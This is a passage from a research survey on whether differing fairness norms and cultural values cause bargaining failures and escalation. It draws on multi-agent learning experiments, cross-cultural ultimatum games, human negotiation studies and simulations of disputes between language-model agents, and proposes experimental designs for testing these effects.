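The researchers used two kinds of learning algorithm. In the first, LOLA, an agent anticipates how its actions will change what the other agent learns. LOLA contains no stated principle of fairness. The second is a form of tit-for-tat in which an agent learns one way of playing that maximises a chosen welfare function and another that minimises its opponent's reward, which it uses when the opponent seems to be cheating. Some of these agents maximised the players' total reward, and others maximised that total minus a penalty for inequality.

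The researchers then paired agents that had trained separately. In the two environments with one obvious form of cooperation, these pairs typically cooperated. In the other two, they did slightly worse than agents that had trained together if they shared a principle, and much worse if they didn't. LOLA agents had the same problem even though nobody had assigned them different principles. In the repeated B and S game, some training runs settled on B and others on S, and agents from different runs failed to cooperate.

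The results for the tit-for-tat agents in the new Coin Game are below. A score of 0 means cooperation broke down, and 1 means the outcome was ideal by at least one of the two principles.

| First agent's principle | Second agent: total | Second agent: less inequality | Second agent: can use either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Less inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Can use either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

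Agents with different fixed principles scored 0.12 when the disadvantaged player cared about inequality and its partner cared only about the total. When the principles were swapped, they scored 0.92, which is as good as many pairs that shared a principle. Disagreement therefore did serious harm in only one of the two arrangements, which the average of 0.52 for mixed pairs hides. The first arrangement probably scored low because a disadvantaged player who cares about inequality takes disagreement coins, and the partner treats this as cheating and punishes it. In the second, the disadvantaged player never takes those coins, so there is nothing to punish. Baumann (2022) makes the same point more generally in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that one agent may regard an outcome as fair while the other regards it as exploitation, even if both can see all the payoffs.

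The contrast is also partly due to selection, because the researchers discarded training runs in which agents meant to maximise the total in the B and S game learned to choose S instead. That is reasonable if the aim is to show what happens when principles differ, but we can't tell from the experiment how often independently trained agents would end up with different principles.

### Agents that can switch principles

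Stastny and colleagues propose norm-adaptive policies, which follow different norms in different circumstances. They give the tit-for-tat agent a set of welfare functions instead of one, and the agent starts by following one from the set. If its opponent departs from the expected behaviour, the agent checks whether that behaviour fits another welfare function in the set. If it does, the agent redraws its own welfare function at random. Otherwise, it punishes the opponent.

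Letting agents switch principles largely solved the problem in the new Coin Game. No score fell below 0.69 when at least one agent could switch, and agents scored 0.91 when both could. In the repeated B and S game, agents failed to coordinate only when they had no principle in common.

But an opponent can exploit a flexible agent. If the first player accepts either principle and the second accepts only the egalitarian one, they will always settle on S, and the first player gets 2 instead of 4. That is still better than insisting on B, because two stubborn players get nothing, so the first player loses by being flexible only if the second would have given way. Two flexible players who choose at random until they match will fail once on average, then settle on B or S with equal probability. From then on, the first player can expect 3 per round and the second 1.5. Against a flexible partner,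 a stubborn first player gets 4 and a stubborn second player gets 2. Each therefore has a reason to be stubborn, or to pretend to be, but if both act on it they get nothing.

Stastny and colleagues argue that no design can fully escape this trade-off. An agent that does well with partners who hold many different principles has to give way to some of them, and a partner who knows this can gain by refusing to move. How flexible a company should make its negotiating agent probably depends on which agents it will meet. The company loses little through flexibility if most other agents are stubborn anyway, but a lot if most of them would have yielded.

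### Offers and refusals in fifteen societies

So far the principles have come from formulas. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) provides the best-known evidence that real communities differ in what they accept as fair. Field researchers ran the ultimatum game in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers in twelve countries. In each pair, one player proposed how to divide a day or two's wages, and if the other refused, both got nothing. Most games were anonymous.

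University students in industrial countries offer about 44 per cent on average. In the small-scale societies, average offers ranged from 26 per cent among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 per cent among the Lamelara, who hunt whales in Indonesia, and refusals varied even more.

| Group | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Hadza, small camps (Tanzania) | 27% | 8 of 29 |
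| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 51% | 0 of 51 |

The Machiguenga and the Hadza made similarly low offers, but the Machiguenga almost always accepted them, while the Hadza often refused them. The Au and Gnau refused offers above half about as often as they refused low ones. In nearly every group where the researchers could estimate which offer would have earned the most money, people offered more than that, so fear of refusal doesn't explain the generosity.

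Henrich and colleagues suggest that people asked themselves what familiar situation the game resembled, then behaved as they would in that situation. Among the Au and Gnau, accepting a gift creates a debt that the giver can call in later, and a large gift also makes the receiver subordinate. Aché hunters leave their catch at the edge of the camp for others to find and share. The Hadza share meat widely but often reluctantly, because they fear gossip and exclusion.

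These explanations fit well, but the researchers came up with them after the games and might have explained a different result equally well. A stronger test uses the researchers' rankings of the societies by how much people gain from working together and how much they rely on markets. Together these rankings explained 68 per cent of the variation in average offers between groups, while age, sex and relative wealth explained almost none of the variation in individuals' offers. The comparison still covers fewer than twenty groups, some with very few games.

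The obvious objections are that the experiments differed from place to place, or that people didn't believe they were anonymous or would play only once. Henrich and colleagues reply that they used identical procedures, found no effect of the experimenter where they could check, and often confirmed in conversation that people had understood. They first concluded that individual characteristics do not explain behaviour and that play generally reflects everyday life. Their fuller report, *"Economic Man" in Cross-Cultural Perspective* (2005), is a little more cautious, concluding that individual characteristics do not "robustly" explain behaviour and that play reflects everyday life "in many cases". Later fieldwork extended the project to 23 societies and found that people in industrialised countries are at one end of the human range.

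The games paired people within their own communities, so they did not test what happens when people with different ideas of fairness play each other. For example, a Lamelara proposer might offer 60 per cent because that seems proper, and a Gnau responder might refuse because accepting would create a debt. Both would then get nothing, even though neither was being greedy.

### Tests with language models

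The obvious test for LLM agents would be to give one agent the utilitarian principle and the other the egalitarian principle, then have them play the asymmetric game. The agents would then swap principles and play again, and the results would be compared with those of pairs that share a principle. Recent studies have used similar designs, but not this exact one.

The closest study of negotiators who disagree about fairness is probably *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026). Two agents, running on Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, debated for three rounds how to divide beds, ventilators, drugs and nursing hours among eight hospital patients. One agent received texts on one of six ethical frameworks. The other had either no framework or instructions to discriminate by age, race and other characteristics. None of the 600 debates paired two different frameworks. Each agent submitted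 its own final allocation, so the agents lost nothing by disagreeing.

The study does show that agents may not follow a principle closely when told to. Agents told to be utilitarian scored 5.17 on expected survival, the utilitarian measure, while agents told to give extra weight to the disadvantaged scored 5.54. Agents told to put the worst-off patient first, following the philosopher John Rawls, met at least 67 per cent of every patient's needs on average, compared with 74 per cent for those told to favour the disadvantaged. If agents follow their principles this loosely, two agents assigned different principles may not disagree, much as agents assigned different cultures may not express them.

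Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, paired agents with different instructions. Six models played 2,700 ultimatum games over $10, with up to five rounds of offers, as greedy, fair or selfless agents. Pairs of fair agents always agreed, and even pairs of greedy agents agreed 93.7 per cent of the time. However, greed and selflessness are attitudes to one's own payoff, and "fair" agents in this study all aimed for an even split, so two of them had nothing to disagree about. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) trains agents on 25 pairs of opposed personas, but these mostly differ over matters such as speed, tradition or the use of data, not over how to divide a gain.

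An experimenter who ran the direct test would have to rule out simpler causes of failure. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had a language model represent three groups, each pursuing its own payoff. One representative requested a plan, another (the proposer) chose which plan to put to a vote, and any of the three could veto it. Half the plans benefited all three groups, but the proposer chose one of these in only 6 of 60 games. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, it chose one that benefited all three in 31 of 60. The voters approved every such plan, so the early failures came from poor proposals, not from disagreement over principles.

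Telling agents to be selfish could also produce the same mismatch as a difference in principle. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), this instruction sharply reduced coordination in a repeated Battle of the Sexes. Letting the agents talk may help less than expected, at least with older models. Buscemi and colleagues found that GPT-4o learned to coordinate better in this game without messages than with them, though they ran relatively few games.

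### Can one formula represent a norm?

A welfare function would be a convenient way to give an agent a culture's idea of fairness, because an experimenter could write the function down exactly and check whether the agent follows it. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) offers some support for this approach, citing experiments in which dislike of inequality, concern for the worst-off, a preference for the largest total, and combinations of these describe fairly well how people divide money.

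A norm includes a way to rank outcomes, but also ways to recognise violations and respond to them. Two communities could agree that S is the fair outcome and still clash because one forgives a player who chooses B and the other retaliates. In this game, each player's harshest punishment is to keep choosing its own favourite option, so two players who punish each other get nothing while both continue.

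Impartiality is a bigger obstacle, because many norms depend on who the people are, such as whether one is a guest, an elder or a relative, and an impartial formula ignores this by design. The Gnau's refusal of large gifts also makes little sense if the formula counts only money. The formula would work if its payoffs included how much the resulting debt reduces the gift's value to the recipient, but the payoffs would then contain most of the culture, and someone would have to know the norm already to write them down.

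Norms also depend on what people think they are doing. When the Orma of Kenya played a game in which everyone could contribute to a common fund, they named it after *harambee*, their villages' custom of collecting money for schools and roads, and they contributed generously. A formula based only on payoffs would treat the game the same way under any name. Language models, like people, respond to how a game is described. In Cobben and colleagues' study, models cooperated in 47 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas that came with a story. When given only the payoffs, they chose the self-interested option about 91 per cent of the time.

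Even where a formula describes a culture well, a small difference between two formulas can make a negotiation fail. Suppose each culture gives weight *a* to the total and 1 − *a* to the worse-off player's payoff. In the asymmetric game, B scores 5*a* + (1 − *a*) = 1 + 4*a*, and S scores 4*a* + 2(1 − *a*) = 2 + 2*a*, so agents choose B if *a* is above ½. Agents from cultures with weights of 0.45 and 0.55 have almost the same view of fairness, but they will choose different options and get nothing. Agents with weights of 0.6 and 1 differ far more, but both will choose B.

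## How disputes escalate, among people and among agents

Two agents with different ideas of fairness can fail to reach a deal without any hostility, but disputes more often fail because both sides get angry and stop looking for one. *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (Rakshit, Hale and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from KODIS, the collection of role-played disputes, that broke down in nine messages.

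A buyer asks for a refund because a basketball jersey is not the one they ordered. The seller denies this but offers $50 for its return, asks for an apology, and proposes that both remove their bad reviews of each other. The buyer likes the last idea but wants a full refund. Then they argue over whether the website advertised a Kobe Bryant jersey. When the buyer mentions a screenshot, the seller writes, "Now you are lying." The buyer threatens to publish the screenshot, and the seller threatens to report the buyer for fraud. The buyer then mocks a typing error and threatens to go to the Attorney General. The seller walks away, so neither gets the bad review removed, although both wanted that.

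The quarrel goes through four steps:

1. One side reads a move as an insult or a breach of the rules.
2. That side sends a hostile reply.
3. Attention shifts from what each side wants to who is to blame, and then to how each can hurt the other.
4. One side walks away.

### Where a difference in norms could enter

Different norms could make any of the steps more likely, though two people from the same town could also have this quarrel. In the late-delivery case, a supplier who expects an apology before any talk of money may take the penalty clause as an accusation, while the buyer considers it routine. If the supplier then goes quiet to avoid showing anger, the buyer may take the silence for indifference and push harder.

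Once a buyer and a supplier start to argue about blame, they may appeal to different rules. The buyer cites the contract, the supplier cites ten years of loyalty, and neither persuades the other. The buyer may see a threat to sue as an ordinary bargaining move, while the supplier sees it as the end of the relationship. Norms could also affect who leaves, because one community may consider walking out shameful while another considers it a proper defence of honour.

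Studies of human negotiators support some of these possibilities better than others. Much of the research is about deal-making, and it often compares same-culture pairs from different cultures without including mixed-culture pairs.

### American and Japanese negotiators

The best-known evidence that mixed-culture pairs do worse comes from Brett and Okumura (1998), in *Inter and Intra-Cultural Negotiation*. They compared 47 American, 18 Japanese and 30 mixed pairs in a simulated negotiation. The mixed pairs achieved lower joint gains than either kind of same-culture pair, so the shortfall can't be explained just by one nationality bargaining badly.

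The mixed-culture pairs understood less about each other's priorities and were worse at seeing the value of an issue on which both sides wanted the same thing. Even when they had information about priorities, they turned less of it into joint gains. Negotiators can fail in all these ways without getting angry. The experiment is good evidence that people from different cultures miss trades, but it does not show that they escalate disputes.

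Differences in how people share information may explain part of the result. Adair, Okumura and Brett (2001), in *Negotiation behavior when cultures collide*, analysed transcripts of American and Japanese managers negotiating. The Americans exchanged information directly, whether their partner was American or Japanese, while the Japanese managers were more indirect. A manager used to hearing "the delivery date matters most to us" could easily overlook the same message when it comes as a series of offers that change everything except the delivery date.

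Norms for sharing information may matter more than the broad values that experimenters usually write into personas. In *Culture and negotiation strategy*, Adair, Brett and colleagues report that, of five values and norms they measured among negotiators from France, Russia, Japan, Hong Kong, Brazil and the United States, only the norms for sharing information were directly related to joint gains. Telling an agent how openly to state its priorities might therefore produce a more realistic negotiator than telling it to be collectivist.

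Agents could reproduce the American–Japanese result for reasons unrelated to culture. The LLM agents that Cosentino and colleagues tested had no assigned cultures, yet they also had accurate information about each other's priorities and failed to use it. If an agent with an American persona and one with a Japanese persona miss good trades, the experimenter has to check whether two agents with the same persona miss just as many.

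### Dignity, face and honour at the bargaining table

The theory of dignity, face and honour cultures predicts more specifically that, in a conflict, negotiators from face and honour cultures may have to protect their standing as well as their money, while those from dignity cultures risk little more than losing the deal.

In *Dignity, face, and honor cultures*, Aslani, Ramirez-Marin and colleagues (2016) had students from the United States (dignity), China (face) and Qatar (honour) negotiate a new business relationship face to face with partners from their own country. The Chinese and Qatari pairs relied more on competitive strategies than the American pairs did. The Chinese and Qatari pairs also shared less information, created less value and divided it less equally, according to IÉSEG's *International business negotiation*, an interview with two of the researchers.

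The Chinese result contradicts the common idea that negotiators from East Asia seek harmony. Jingjing Yao, one of the researchers, says that people may well seek harmony with friends and family but compete hard with a new business partner. The researchers think that people starting a new relationship in a face or honour culture have to establish who ranks higher, which makes it difficult to see how both sides could win.

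IÉSEG also describes a 2013 study in which negotiators from an honour culture were more generous than those from a dignity culture as long as they did not feel threatened. People in honour cultures therefore seem to cooperate readily until someone insults them, and then to fight harder than others would.

If that is right, a dispute between a buyer from a dignity culture and a seller from an honour culture could escalate because the buyer doesn't realise how an insult affects the seller. The buyer calls the seller a liar to vent anger, and the seller has to respond. This is only a prediction from the theory. In the 2016 study, both negotiators in each pair came from the same country, and they were making a deal rather than settling a grievance.

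### When anger works and when it backfires

The evidence on anger is stronger, because experimenters can control how angry an opponent seems. Hale and colleagues expect anger to provoke retaliation where a person's worth depends on others, partly because of experiments from 2010 with students at an American university. In one experiment, 155 students sold mobile phones to a buyer who was really a computer program. All the students received the same offers, but some were told that the buyer was angry. European American students conceded more to the angry buyer than to the calm one, while students of East Asian background conceded less.

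The researchers then told some students that anger was normal and acceptable in negotiations, and told others that it was unacceptable. In both cases, the difference between East Asian and European American students disappeared. East Asian students who were told anger was acceptable conceded as much as European Americans usually did, and European Americans who were told it was unacceptable conceded as little as East Asian students usually did. This is unusually good evidence that a norm caused the difference, rather than some other feature of the students' backgrounds.

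The experiments are limited because the students were selling phones to a stranger, not arguing about a past wrong, and many of those with East Asian backgrounds were living in the United States or had grown up there. The students also knew nothing about the buyer's culture. *Not all anger is created equal* examines how the culture of the person expressing anger matters, starting from the stereotype that East Asians show little emotion and European Americans show a lot. Negotiators who share the stereotype may read the same angry sentence differently depending on the writer's culture.

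To test whether anger norms cause escalation in a simulation, an experimenter can give two agents with different cultural personas the same explicit rule about anger. If the agents stop escalating, the anger norm was probably responsible. If they don't, the cause lies elsewhere in the personas.

### KODIS and its impasses

KODIS contains far more disputes than any of these studies. Hale and colleagues recruited 4,061 people from over 75 countries to argue about the jersey online, but most of the data come from a few countries. The published counts imply 1,315 same-country pairs, 826 of them American, and 341 mixed-country pairs. The remaining 749 participants argued with GPT-4 because no human partner joined in time.

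About 18 per cent of the disputes between people ended in an impasse, compared with 3.5 per cent in CaSiNo, an earlier collection of deal-making dialogues. The two figures come from different tasks, and the 18 per cent combines same-country and mixed pairs, so the gap should not be attributed to culture. An expert in dispute resolution helped design the jersey scenario to provoke strong emotions. Buyer and seller read conflicting accounts of what happened, the jersey was a present for a sick nephew, and each side learned that the other had attacked its reputation.

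The payments may also have produced some impasses. Participants could earn a bonus of up to $3, in proportion to how many of their 100 points they won, but they got a fixed $0.70 if the dispute ended without agreement. So a settlement worth less than about 23 points paid less than walking away. A buyer who had put 70 points on the refund and 10 on removing the seller's review would earn $0.30 by accepting the removal alone, so it would be sensible to walk away from that offer even without being angry.

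To find an effect of culture, researchers would have to compare the impasse rates of mixed-culture and same-culture pairs, and nationality is only a rough guide to which pairs are mixed. Hale and colleagues grouped countries by their participants' dignity, face and honour scores. The United States, Canada, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands fell into one group, so an American and a Canadian would hardly count as a mixed-culture pair. Mexico, Poland, Greece and Turkey fell into another group. None of the grouped countries was in East Asia, so KODIS is a poor test of what the theory predicts about face cultures.

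The three types are also less distinct in individuals than in the theory. People with higher dignity scores tended to have slightly higher face scores too (a correlation of 0.17). An agent that treats dignity and face as opposites would misrepresent many of these participants.

### How anger comes back

Rakshit and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the emotions in 2,025 disputes from KODIS turn by turn. Buyers generally started out angrier than sellers, regardless of how the dispute ended. In the disputes that failed, sellers responded to anger with anger and buyers became angrier still. In those that ended in agreement, sellers stayed calm and the buyers' anger faded. The two patterns diverged almost immediately after the first round.

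Compassion followed a similar course. Sellers who reached an agreement expressed more compassion at the beginning, and buyers responded in kind. Sellers in the failed disputes showed little from the start.

This fits the idea of escalation well, but it does not prove that the sellers' anger caused the impasses. Some sellers may have arrived less willing to settle, which would explain their lack of compassion, their anger and their failure to settle. Others may have faced nastier buyers. An experimenter could separate these causes by scripting the seller's replies and randomly assigning calm or angry ones. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) tests a different intervention, adding language-model mediators to the same jersey dispute.

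Among the quarter of disputes in which people reported the most frustration, 33 per cent ended in an impasse, compared with 6 per cent in the quarter with the least. But participants reported their frustration after the dispute, and failing to reach an agreement is itself frustrating. GPT-4o's emotion ratings explained almost half of the variation in how buyers felt about the process and their partner, whereas a similar analysis of deal-making had explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in satisfaction. Part of that improvement comes from using GPT-4o, whose ratings explained an average of 27 per cent of the variation in feelings about the jersey dispute, compared with 11 per cent for the older emotion classifier from the deal-making study.

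Emotions may not have the same consequences everywhere. Hale and colleagues fitted a statistical model on pairs of Americans to predict people's satisfaction from GPT-4o's ratings of the emotions in the dialogue. It explained 24 per cent of the variation among other pairs of Americans, 14 per cent among pairs of Mexicans and 5 per cent among pairs of South Africans. They think that anger probably has different effects in South Africa and that GPT-4o probably also misreads how South Africans express it, so people from each culture should check the ratings.

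### Agents in the same dispute

In *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues compared 248 human jersey disputes from KODIS with 1,000 between LLM agents. GPT-4o mini produced 500 of the agent disputes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash produced 250 each. All three models are now well out of date.

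The researchers gave each agent a personality but no culture. Each prompt contained 15 adjectives describing the agent's extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness, with "very" or "a bit" to mark the strength of each trait. The researchers drew these profiles from the distribution of personalities among the human participants, so the agents matched the participants as a group rather than individually.

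They then sorted every move by what it appealed to. Cooperative moves include proposals, concessions and statements of what someone needs. Competitive moves are threats (power) and appeals to rules or fairness (rights). Neutral moves include statements of fact. The table shows how people and agents responded to each other.

| | Answered a competitive move with another | Answered a non-competitive move with a competitive one | Answered a competitive move with a non-competitive one | Answered a cooperative move with another |
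|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34.8% | 22.7% | 89.3% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.8% | 41.7% | 86.0% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.4% | 16.5% | 68.8% | 73.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.1% | 10.9% | 98.2% | 89.8% |

GPT-4o mini answered competitive moves with competitive moves of its own more often than people did, and Claude did so much less often. Small differences in this rate matter a lot because a spiral requires several such replies in a row. If each reply were independent, a competitive move would lead to three more in succession about 4 per cent of the time among people, 12 per cent with GPT-4o mini and 0.2 per cent with Claude. An experimenter studying how culture affects escalation would therefore see plenty of escalation with GPT-4o mini and almost none with Claude, even before assigning the agents a culture.

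These rates are rough. If every competitive move got a reply that was either competitive or non-competitive, the figures in the first and third columns would add up to 100 per cent. They add up to 124 for people and 95 for Gemini, perhaps because one reply can contain both a threat and an offer, and some moves get no reply. Appeals to fairness also count as competitive, even when polite. Comparing people and models within a column is safer than comparing the columns.

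People and agents also argued about different things. Statements of fact made up 21 to 23 per cent of people's moves but only about 2 to 3 per cent of GPT-4o mini's and Gemini's. People tended to start with what had happened before moving on to proposals and concessions, while the agents made proposals from the beginning and conceded early. Claude was the exception, with statements of fact making up about 20 per cent of its moves. So GPT-4o mini and Gemini mostly avoided arguing about what the website had said, which is where the human example turned hostile.

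Which role had the advantage, and by how much, depended on the model. In the regression results, human buyers scored about 6 points more than human sellers. Claude buyers scored about 24 points more than Claude sellers, while GPT-4o mini sellers scored about 34 points more than GPT-4o mini buyers. This is another reason to swap the roles between cultures.

### Angry words and costly actions

An agent can sound angry and still settle. Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, measured anger in a closely related set of simulated disputes. On their scale, people averaged 0.29, GPT-4.1 about 0.47, Gemini 2.0 Flash about 0.50 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 0.65. Yet Claude walked away least often (almost never), while Gemini did so in 53 per cent of disputes. Which model seems most quarrelsome therefore depends on whether one counts angry words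 or walkouts.

The anger scores come from an automatic classifier, so they could differ from a human reader's judgment. But Claude's replies in the AAAI comparison suggest that the contrast is real, since Claude rarely answered with a threat or an appeal to its rights. It apparently expressed a buyer's indignation and then kept making offers.

Walking away also means less when an agent does it, because the agent loses nothing, whatever its prompt says about the stakes. A person who left the jersey dispute gave up the chance of a larger bonus, and a real supplier who leaves may lose a customer. Researchers therefore have to report separately what agents say, what they offer and whether they leave. They should also make agents give something up to take hostile actions, for example by letting an agent sacrifice some of its own points to reduce the other's. Giving up points to hurt an opponent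 is better evidence of escalation than only writing insults. Researchers should be equally cautious about friendly wording, since the politer Korean messages in Eom and Khandwekar's study may not have caused the extra deals.

Agents can also soften their positions without agreeing. In *Diversity Without Fidelity*, Andric (2026) had five agents negotiate a regulation for up to 15 turns, after which an authority decided any unresolved issues. Agents without a structured memory failed to agree in 314 of 315 runs. In one scenario, DeepSeek V3.2 with its reasoning mode on softened its position in 93 per cent of runs and never took the same path twice, but all 15 runs ended without agreement.

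Keeping private notes on concessions and open issues helped agents reach agreement. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek agreed in 84 of 90 runs when they kept such notes, but giving them the same notes ready-made didn't help. Andric points out that simple programs following textbook concession strategies usually agreed under the same rules, in reply to the objection that it was reasonable for agents to hold out because the authority would decide anyway without penalizing them. None of the agents had a culture, so if two cultural personas reach an impasse in a simulation like this, the lack of notes is more likely to be the cause than their values.

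### Matching the group but not the people

A simulation could match the 18 per cent impasse rate in KODIS even if none of its agents behaved like the human participants. For example, if a third of the disputes used Gemini, which walked away 53 per cent of the time, and the rest used Claude, which almost never did, the overall rate would be about 18 per cent.

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, found this kind of mismatch in a cooperation game. They reran a large experiment in which people on a network repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with their neighbours. If two neighbours both cooperated, each got 7 points. If only one cooperated, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got nothing. If both defected, neither got anything. In one version, 625 players each had four neighbours.

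The researchers tried nine open-weight models and kept Llama 4, whose overall rate of cooperation was closest to the human rate. Like people, its agents cooperated less and less over the early rounds and then levelled off, but its agents varied too little from one to another. In the four-neighbour network, people cooperated in 37 per cent of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between individuals. The agents averaged 29 per cent, with a standard deviation of only 7 points.

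The agents also differed from people in how they decided whether to cooperate. People became steadily more likely to cooperate as more of their neighbours did, and their own last choice also affected how likely they were to cooperate. The agents often responded more sharply to their neighbours' choices, and in the four-neighbour network, agents that had just defected became less likely to cooperate as more of their neighbours cooperated. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random brought some results closer to the human data but did not correct the agents' decision rules.

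Some of the group-level agreement comes from selection, because the researchers chose the model with the best group-level fit out of nine. They can still show that a model can fit the group well and get individuals wrong. This matters for any simulation meant to predict the effect of an intervention. Teaching sellers to stay calm should help if people escalate because they return anger, but it would do nothing for agents that reach the same number of impasses because they stop responding after eight turns.

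A simulation of cultural conflict should therefore reproduce people's rate of impasse, the differences between individuals within each culture, and the chance that a person answers an insult with another. The jersey comparison shows why individual differences matter, since the way anger developed varied much more among human pairs than among agent pairs.

### Stereotyped personas and trained agreeableness

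Personas can exaggerate the influence of a trait. In the AAAI comparison, no personality trait significantly predicted how many points a person won, but with all three models, agents prompted to be more agreeable won significantly fewer points. A person's agreeableness score summarizes questionnaire answers, and their behavior in a dispute also depends on mood, tactics and what the other side just said. An agent is instructed to be "very agreeable" and follows that instruction throughout.

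The difference may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because an effect of personality in 248 human disputes would have to be fairly large to reach significance, and the researchers gave agreeable agents a stronger interest in the apology to reflect the human data. Still, Kwon and colleagues found that agreeableness affected the final score with every model but not among people, and cultural traits probably have the same problem. An agent whose persona "values harmony" would presumably pursue harmony in every turn, even when a real negotiator would push for a better price.

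Some personas would also exaggerate the wrong trait. Agents given a Chinese persona based on harmony would probably be less competitive than agents given an American one, but Aslani and colleagues found that Chinese people were more competitive than Americans when making a new business deal. An honour persona based on quick anger would leave out the generosity that people in honour cultures may show when nobody has insulted them.

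Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues point out, however, that developers optimise most language models to be helpful assistants, not to behave like participants in an experiment, and that this may narrow the range of the models' behaviour. In their benchmark, versions of Llama that others had modified to weaken this training cooperated at systematically different rates from the originals. In the jersey dispute, all three models reciprocated cooperation more often than people did.

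However, GPT-4o mini also answered hostility with hostility more often than people did, and Gemini walked away far more often, so agents are not simply nicer than people. An experimenter can't correct for trained agreeableness by making every persona a little ruder, because the error differs between models and between the steps of a dispute.

A better approach may be to write a norm as a condition and test the agent both when the condition holds and when it doesn't. An honour persona could tell the agent to be generous to a partner who shows respect and to answer any public insult before discussing money. The experimenter would then run the same dispute with and without an insult, scripting the other side's messages. If the agent is just as hostile in both versions, it is following a stereotype of honour rather than the norm.

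## What happens when agents with different values interact

Only a controlled comparison of mixed-culture and same-culture pairs can show that a difference in values causes conflict. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a complete comparison for bargaining. One study ran both kinds of pairs but reported only how much a mediator helped them. Other studies put agents with different values into conversations, games and simulated towns. Their results range from collapse to modest benefits, mostly because the agents were in very different situations.

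### A test of whether difference causes conflict

In the late-delivery case, an experimenter could use one model for both sides and give each side either the relationship-first or the contract-first culture. There would be two kinds of same-culture pair and two kinds of mixed pair, since the buyer could have either culture. Brett and Okumura's experiment with American and Japanese negotiators had much the same structure. All the pairs would negotiate over the same deliveries, with the same points for the penalty, the discount and the apology. If the points changed with the culture, mixed pairs would usually have more to trade, which could hide any harm from the clash of cultures. Agents with no assigned culture would provide a baseline.

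Every kind of pair should be tested on the same cases because outcomes vary so much from case to case. In Eom and Khandwekar's haggling experiment, agents negotiating in English reached a deal 28 per cent of the time over one bicycle and every time over one electronic item. The researchers therefore treated the 12 items, rather than the 430 negotiations, as the independent observations.

The baseline failure rate also needs to be low enough for a clash of values to raise it noticeably. When all 15 runs of a negotiation end without agreement, as happened repeatedly in Andric's simulations, the lower confidence bound on the true failure rate is 80 per cent, which leaves little room for an increase. GPT-4.1 with private notes would be a better baseline, since it reached agreement in 32 of 45 runs.

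The experimenter then has to check that the agents' messages and concessions reflect their assigned values, because many agents in earlier tests never expressed theirs. The experimenter also needs to record impasses, hostile moves and the share of the available joint gain that the agents achieve, and to count walkouts separately from negotiations that run out of turns. In Eom and Khandwekar's main experiment, 118 of the 151 failures were walkouts.

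Comparing the impasse rate of mixed pairs with the average for same-culture pairs can mislead, because one agent can end a negotiation alone. Suppose relationship-first agents decide to walk out 10 per cent of the time and contract-first agents 50 per cent, whoever they are facing. The failure rates are then:

- two relationship-first agents: 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19 per cent;
- two contract-first agents: 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75 per cent;
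- a mixed pair: 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 55 per cent.

Same-culture pairs fail 47 per cent of the time on average, so mixed pairs seem to fail 8 points too often, although no agent has reacted to its partner's culture. If the two walkout rates are *a* and *b*, this false excess is ½(*a* − *b*)². The experimenter can avoid it by using the square root of the product of the two same-culture agreement rates as the baseline. Here that gives √(0.81 × 0.25) = 0.45, which matches the mixed pairs' agreement rate.

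The test would need only about 290 independent negotiations of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in impasses from 20 to 30 per cent. Repeated runs of the same few cases would not be independent, so most of the work would be in writing enough cases.

### Mixed pairs in disputes chosen to fail

*SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026), which builds a test for AI mediators, comes closest to this design. One model searched the web for real disputes, such as a fight over the closure of a New York hospital, and GPT-5.4 rewrote each as a fictional case with up to four topics. Each side had 100 points to divide among the topics, and those weights stayed the same whatever the side's culture. DeepSeek-V3.2 played both sides.

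For the cultural conditions, the researchers gave each agent a summary of American, Chinese or Korean scores on Hofstede's six dimensions. All the agents wrote in English, so language did not vary between pairings. There were three same-culture and three mixed pairings, and each argued 40 disputes, both with and without a mediator.

The 240 combinations of pairing and dispute without a mediator contain most of the comparison that the question requires. But Yun and colleagues report the cultural results only as the mediator's gain:

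gain = (*S*₁ − *S*₀) / (1 − *S*₀)

*S*₀ measures how much the two sides agree at the end without a mediator, from 0 to 1, and *S*₁ is the same measure with a mediator. A pair that reaches 0.4 alone and 0.6 with a mediator has a gain of 0.2/0.6, or 33 per cent. A pair that reaches 0.1 alone and 0.4 with a mediator has the same gain, 0.3/0.9. The gains therefore don't show which pairs agreed more on their own.

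Mediators' gains were smaller when the disputants' cultural profiles were further from American norms, though culture had the smallest effect of the five factors in the study. The mediators may have been worse at helping agents with East Asian profiles. A cultural clash between disputants doesn't seem to explain the pattern, because two agents with the same Chinese profile are far from American norms but have no cultural difference between them.

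Yun and colleagues kept only disputes that had ended in impasse in all three trial runs, which they ran before giving any agent a culture. This was sensible for testing mediators, but it left little room for cultural differences to cause more impasses, even in the unmediated disputes. The degree of agreement could still vary between pairings.

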